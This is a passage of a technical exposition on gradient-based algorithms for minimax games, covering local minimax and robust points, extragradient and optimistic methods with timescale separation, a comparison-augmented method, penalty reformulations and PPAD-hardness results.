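The threshold A/B grows without limit as B approaches zero. In the game −x² + xy − (μ/2)y², with μ between 0 and 1/2, the threshold is 2/μ. At μ = 0 the game is −x² + xy, and its Jacobian at the origin has rows (2/γ, −1/γ) and (1, 0). The trace, 2/γ, is positive for every γ, so gradient descent ascent never converges to the origin, although the origin is both a local and a global minimax point. Zhang and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.9 that adding momentum or alternating the players' updates does not change this, whatever the settings.

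Chae and colleagues describe the eigenvalues for a general singular B. Besides the two groups that Jin and colleagues found, a third comes from flat directions of B along which the payoff starts to change once x moves. These eigenvalues are approximately ±ic/√γ, where c measures how strongly x affects the payoff in such a direction. They are almost purely imaginary, so the players mainly circle the point, and a much smaller real part determines whether they approach it. In the game xy the real part is exactly zero, so the flow moves in closed curves. Each discrete step, however, multiplies the distance, suitably measured, by √(1 + η²/γ), which is above 1.

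The extragradient method changes this. Each player first takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to step from the original point. If λ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, gradient descent ascent multiplies the corresponding disturbance by 1 + ηλ, while extragradient multiplies it by 1 + ηλ + η²λ². For a purely imaginary λ = iω, the squared sizes of these factors are

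1 + η²ω² and 1 − η²ω² + η⁴ω⁴.

The second is below 1 whenever ηω is between 0 and 1. For any small enough step size, the trial step therefore makes extragradient converge to the solution of xy instead of circling it.

In −x² + xy, this damping has to compete with the negative curvature in x. For the more general payoff −(a/2)x² + cxy, with a above 0 and γ large, the curvature raises the squared factor by about ηa/γ, and the damping lowers it by about η²c²/γ. Extragradient is therefore stable only if

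η > a/c².

Both effects are proportional to 1/γ, so raising the ratio does not help. The max-player has to take large steps instead. For −x² + xy, η must be greater than 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same result in general terms. At the origin of −x² + xy, extragradient fails if the players use equal step sizes or if the max-player's step size tends to zero, but some other combinations of step sizes work. The same is true of optimistic gradient descent, which avoids extragradient's trial step by reusing the previous gradient. Each update is k times the current gradient step, minus the previous gradient step. The standard choice is k = 2, but values just above 1 are the most stable. With k just above 1, the method converges to the origin if the max-player's step size is between 1 and the reciprocal of the min-player's.

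Many analyses replace an algorithm with its flow, which assumes that all steps are tiny, so they miss convergence that requires large steps. This problem does not arise at strict local minimax points, where both methods are stable with small steps once the ratio is large enough.

### Optimistic descent and local robust points

Zhang and colleagues also define a weaker kind of solution, the local robust point, at which each player allows for some uncertainty about the opponent's choice. For some sequence of radii ε that shrinks to zero, or is zero throughout, x* must locally minimise the largest payoff over all y within ε of y*. For a sequence of its own, y* must locally maximise the smallest payoff over all x within ε of x*. Every local saddle, local minimax and local maximin point qualifies. Zhang and colleagues hoped that this wider class would describe the limits of gradient methods better,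 and in the smallest games it does. Their Proposition F.15 concerns the payoffs

f(x,y) = ½ax² + cxy + ½by²,

where x and y are single numbers and c² is not equal to ab. If gradient descent ascent, extragradient or optimistic descent is stable at the origin, the origin is a local robust point. Conversely, whenever the origin is a local robust point, optimistic descent converges to it for some choice of step sizes and k.

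Extragradient does not have the second property. In the game −x² + xy + ½y², the largest payoff over |y| ≤ ε is ε|x| − x² + ε²/2, which has a local minimum at x = 0, and the smallest payoff over |x| ≤ ε is ½y² − ε|y| − ε², which has a local maximum at y = 0. The origin is therefore a local robust point, but no choice of step sizes makes extragradient stable there. Optimistic descent does converge there, for example with step sizes 0.36 for the min-player and 0.72 for the max-player and k = 1.05. Whether this is a success is debatable, because A = −2 and B = 1, so each player is at the worst nearby choice if the other does not move. The match with optimistic descent supports the view that local robust points describe where an algorithm can stop, but not that stopping there is good for either player.

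With two numbers per player, even the match breaks down. Proposition F.16 uses the game

f(x,y) = −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + y₂².

The first two terms have a local minimax point at the origin, and the last two have a local maximin point there. Optimistic descent needs a max-player step above 1 and a min-player step below 1 for the first pair of variables, and the reverse for the second pair. No pair of step sizes satisfies both, and gradient descent ascent and extragradient also fail. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each coordinate may need its own step size, as in the optimiser Adam, which is common in GAN training.

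### The open problem of 2023

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle point, meaning a stationary point where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Chae and colleagues asked in 2023 whether any method for games that uses only gradients and function values has a similar guarantee of converging to local minimax points and nothing else.

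Chae and colleagues were motivated by mode collapse, a common failure in GAN training in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the data. Ian Goodfellow had attributed it to training that finds a maximin solution instead of a minimax one. This can easily happen, as in the game (3/2)x² + 2xy + ½y², where equal step sizes lead to the maximin point. Chae and colleagues do not present evidence that this mechanism causes mode collapse in practice, so solving their problem might not prevent it.

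Their own partial answer is extragradient with a timescale ratio. They assume that the norm of the Hessian is at most L everywhere and that η is below 1/L. At a stationary point where the full Hessian is invertible, they prove that the method is stable for all large ratios, for some range of step sizes, exactly when three conditions hold:

- B is negative semidefinite.
- The restricted Schur complement, which ignores moves that let the max-player gain along a flat direction, is positive semidefinite.
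- The nearly imaginary eigenvalues do not drift too far towards instability, compared with 1/L.

The last condition again compares damping with curvature. For −(a/2)x² + cxy, it requires a/c² to be below 1/L, because the step size η must lie between the two. The game −x²/20 + xy satisfies this condition, and any η between 0.1 and about 0.95 works. For −x² + xy, where gradient descent ascent failed, a/c² is 2 and 1/L is about 0.41, so the guarantee does not apply.

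Chae and colleagues also prove that almost no starting point leads to a given stationary point if B has a positive eigenvalue there or the restricted Schur complement has a negative one. The result assumes that at least one of these two matrices is invertible, that η is below about 0.62/L, and that the ratio is large enough.

Such methods can be unstable at some local minimax points even when the timescale ratio is large, and they require computing a suitable ratio. *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Kim and Kim, 2024) addresses both problems with a method that updates the players alternately and raises the ratio during training. Later experiments used a ratio of about t^0.45 at step t.

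These methods can still converge to points that are not local minimax, because their limits are guaranteed to satisfy only necessary conditions. For example, extragradient is stable at the origin for both xy − y⁴ and xy + y⁴. The two games have the same second derivatives there, but the origin is a local minimax point only in the first. A method whose convergence depends on second derivatives alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

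### Comparing payoffs as well as gradients

To distinguish such games, an algorithm has to check whether the max-player could do better a short distance away. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proposes a three-part method, comparison-augmented gradient descent ascent, that does this by comparing function values.

The first part is a gradient step with an auxiliary point ȳ, which follows the max-player's choice slowly. With η = 1/(4L) and a positive number s, the updates are

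x′ = x − (η/γ)∇ₓf(x,y),

ỹ = y + η(∇ᵧf(x,y) − s(y − ȳ)),

ȳ′ = ȳ + (ηs/γ)(y − ȳ).

The extra term pulls y towards ȳ. If γ is large, ȳ hardly moves while y adjusts, so the max-player in effect maximises f − (s/2)‖y − ȳ‖². The second derivative of this payoff in y is B − sI, which is invertible even where B is singular. At a fixed point y equals ȳ, so the term vanishes and the stationary points of the game are unchanged.

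In −x² + xy, the min-player's effective curvature becomes −2 + 1/s, which is positive when s is below 1/2. The origin is then stable once γ is large enough. The max-player does not need the large steps that extragradient requires.

The second part is the comparison. The algorithm picks a random reply ŷ within a distance ℓ of ỹ and checks whether

f(x′,ŷ) > f(x′,ỹ) + ϑ.

If so, the max-player moves to ŷ, and otherwise to ỹ. The margin ϑ is

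ϑ = ℓ√(Lℓ(‖∇f(x,y)‖ + s‖y − ȳ‖)).

Near a false solution like the origin of xy + y⁴, the gradient tends to zero, and the margin shrinks with it. The gain from a random reply does not shrink, because ŷ can always be up to ℓ away, so the max-player eventually accepts a reply and leaves. Near a true solution, the margin has to prevent such jumps. In the game xy, where L = 1, at a distance d from the origin, a random reply gains at most about ℓd. The margin is at least ℓ√(ℓd), which is larger once d is somewhat below ℓ, because the square root shrinks more slowly than the possible gain.

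Suitable values of s, γ and ℓ depend on the solution, so the third part finds them by trial. Each trial has a scale σ and sets s = Lσ, γ = 1/σ² and ℓ = σ. It starts with a small random disturbance. Step n, counting from zero, may be no longer than α²(1 − α)ⁿ, where α is at most 1/2 and is smaller when the trial starts closer to a stationary point. These limits add up to α, so a trial that never exceeds them must converge. When a step is too long, the algorithm discards it and starts a new trial.

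Each of the first trials starts where the previous one stopped and halves σ. If they all fail, the algorithm draws new starting points from a normal distribution around the original one, with a random scale each time. It runs more trials before this switch when the original start is close to a stationary point, where the nearby search is most likely to succeed.

Two theorems describe what the algorithm achieves. Both assume that the Hessian of f is bounded by L everywhere.

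- The local theorem concerns a calm local minimax point, where the max-player's reply need be no larger than a constant times the min-player's move. If the full Hessian is invertible there, the algorithm converges to the point from every sufficiently close start. After finitely many restarts, the remaining distance is at most a bound that shrinks by a fixed factor with each step.
- The global theorem assumes that the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point and that at least one calm local minimax point exists. From any start that is not itself stationary, the algorithm then converges to a calm local minimax point with probability 1.

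The proof of the global theorem divides the false solutions into two groups. If y* is not a local maximiser, random comparisons eventually find a better reply. If y* is a local maximiser but the min-player could gain, the gradient step is unstable in some direction, and because each trial starts with a random disturbance, the method converges to the point with probability zero.

This is progress on the open problem, since the limits are local minimax points and not just candidates that pass a test. But the global theorem depends on random restarts eventually producing a start close enough to a solution. In a space with many dimensions, a restart is very unlikely to land in a given small neighbourhood, and Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on the number of steps. For a network with millions of weights, convergence with probability 1 could take impractically long.

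Here too, nondegeneracy, the requirement that the Hessian be invertible, excludes networks with redundant weights and every other game whose solutions form a curve, such as sin(x + y). Chae and colleagues show that their extragradient method finds points on the line of solutions of ½x₁² + x₂y₂ − ½(y₁ − y₃)², so this older method still covers some games that the newer theorems do not.

The experiments test the gradient step and the comparison with fixed settings and no restarts. One payoff is

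f(x,y) = x²/2 + xy + 0.02(1 − cos 10y)²,

in which the last term behaves like 50y⁴ near zero. The origin is a false solution, and the true ones are near (−0.277, 0.277) and (0.277, −0.277). A second payoff has two numbers per player and solutions where B is singular. From 30 starts very close to the origin, the new method approached true solutions in both games. Without the comparison step, the same gradient updates went to the false one.

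The extragradient methods of Chae and colleagues and of Kim and Kim also failed to reach a true solution. In the second game, the variables x₁ and y₁, whose payoff is −x₁²/2 + x₁y₁ plus higher-order terms, oscillated. The damping calculation predicts this for the method of Chae and colleagues, which would need η above 1, whereas the experiment used 1/36. These games are small and designed to expose a particular weakness, and the runs started next to the false solution. The results confirm that the comparison step works as intended, but they give little evidence about how the method that uses it would perform on a GAN.

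In a separate test on the function xy, the algorithm accepted no random replies when it used its margin, and it converged to the origin. With the margin set to zero, it accepted about 1,005 replies in a typical run of 2,000 steps and kept jumping around the solution.

### Settling for stationary points

Other researchers aim lower and ask only for a stationary point, but want a bound on the computation. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, turn the game into a minimisation problem. For a fixed p above L, let

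G(x,y) = the maximum over v of f(x,v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖², minus f(x,y).

This gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the gradient of f in y is zero. The inner maximisation is easy because the quadratic term makes it strongly concave. The method runs gradient descent in both variables on f + ρG, where the penalty weight ρ is large enough to keep the gradient of f in y near zero.

The game −x² + 5xy − y² shows how this works. Here L = 7, and with p = 8 the penalised payoff is

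(21/4)x² + (ρ/5 − 1)(y − 5x/2)².

The first term is the envelope, and the second penalises the distance from the best reply. For ρ above 5, the origin is an ordinary minimum that gradient descent reaches without a timescale ratio.

Dong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method finds a point with gradient norm at most ε within about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This is the usual rate of gradient descent on a nonconvex function. One assumption, a regularity condition, holds if B is invertible wherever the max-player's gradient is zero in the relevant region. The game xy violates this condition, so flat directions are an obstacle here too.

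Earlier guarantees of this kind typically required every stationary point of the max-player to be a global maximum, or imposed a global condition on the gradients relative to one solution. Dong and colleagues assume neither condition, but their method may stop where the max-player is at a local minimum. In one of their examples, the payoff is 0 at a stationary point where the max-player could get 12.5 by choosing a different y.

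A stronger guarantee is possible when the max-player's problem is easy enough to solve directly. Jin and colleagues analyse a method that finds a reply within ε of the global maximum at each step and then takes a gradient step in x against it. After T steps, a randomly chosen iterate is close to a stationary point of the global envelope φ. The expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of φ falls in proportion to 1/√T until it reaches a floor proportional to ε. Adversarial training resembles this method when the attacker takes many steps for each update of the classifier. The guarantee applies only if the attack comes close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues observed clustered losses, which suggest that it does but do not prove it.

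Bernasconi, Castiglioni and their colleagues proved that finding even approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard in general when the game has constraints. The result holds even for quadratic payoffs, so the difficulty does not come from derivatives above the second order. It is consistent with the rate of Dong and colleagues, which relies on regularity assumptions that a hard instance need not satisfy, and with the convergence theorems of Hu and Simchi-Levi, which cover games without constraints and do not bound the running time.

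The hardness results do not automatically apply to local minimax points, because a hard instance may have none. But at a calm local minimax point of a constrained game, neither player can gain to first order by a permitted move, so the point is stationary in the constrained sense. A method that first finds a stationary point and then applies the second-order tests therefore cannot work efficiently on every such game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.
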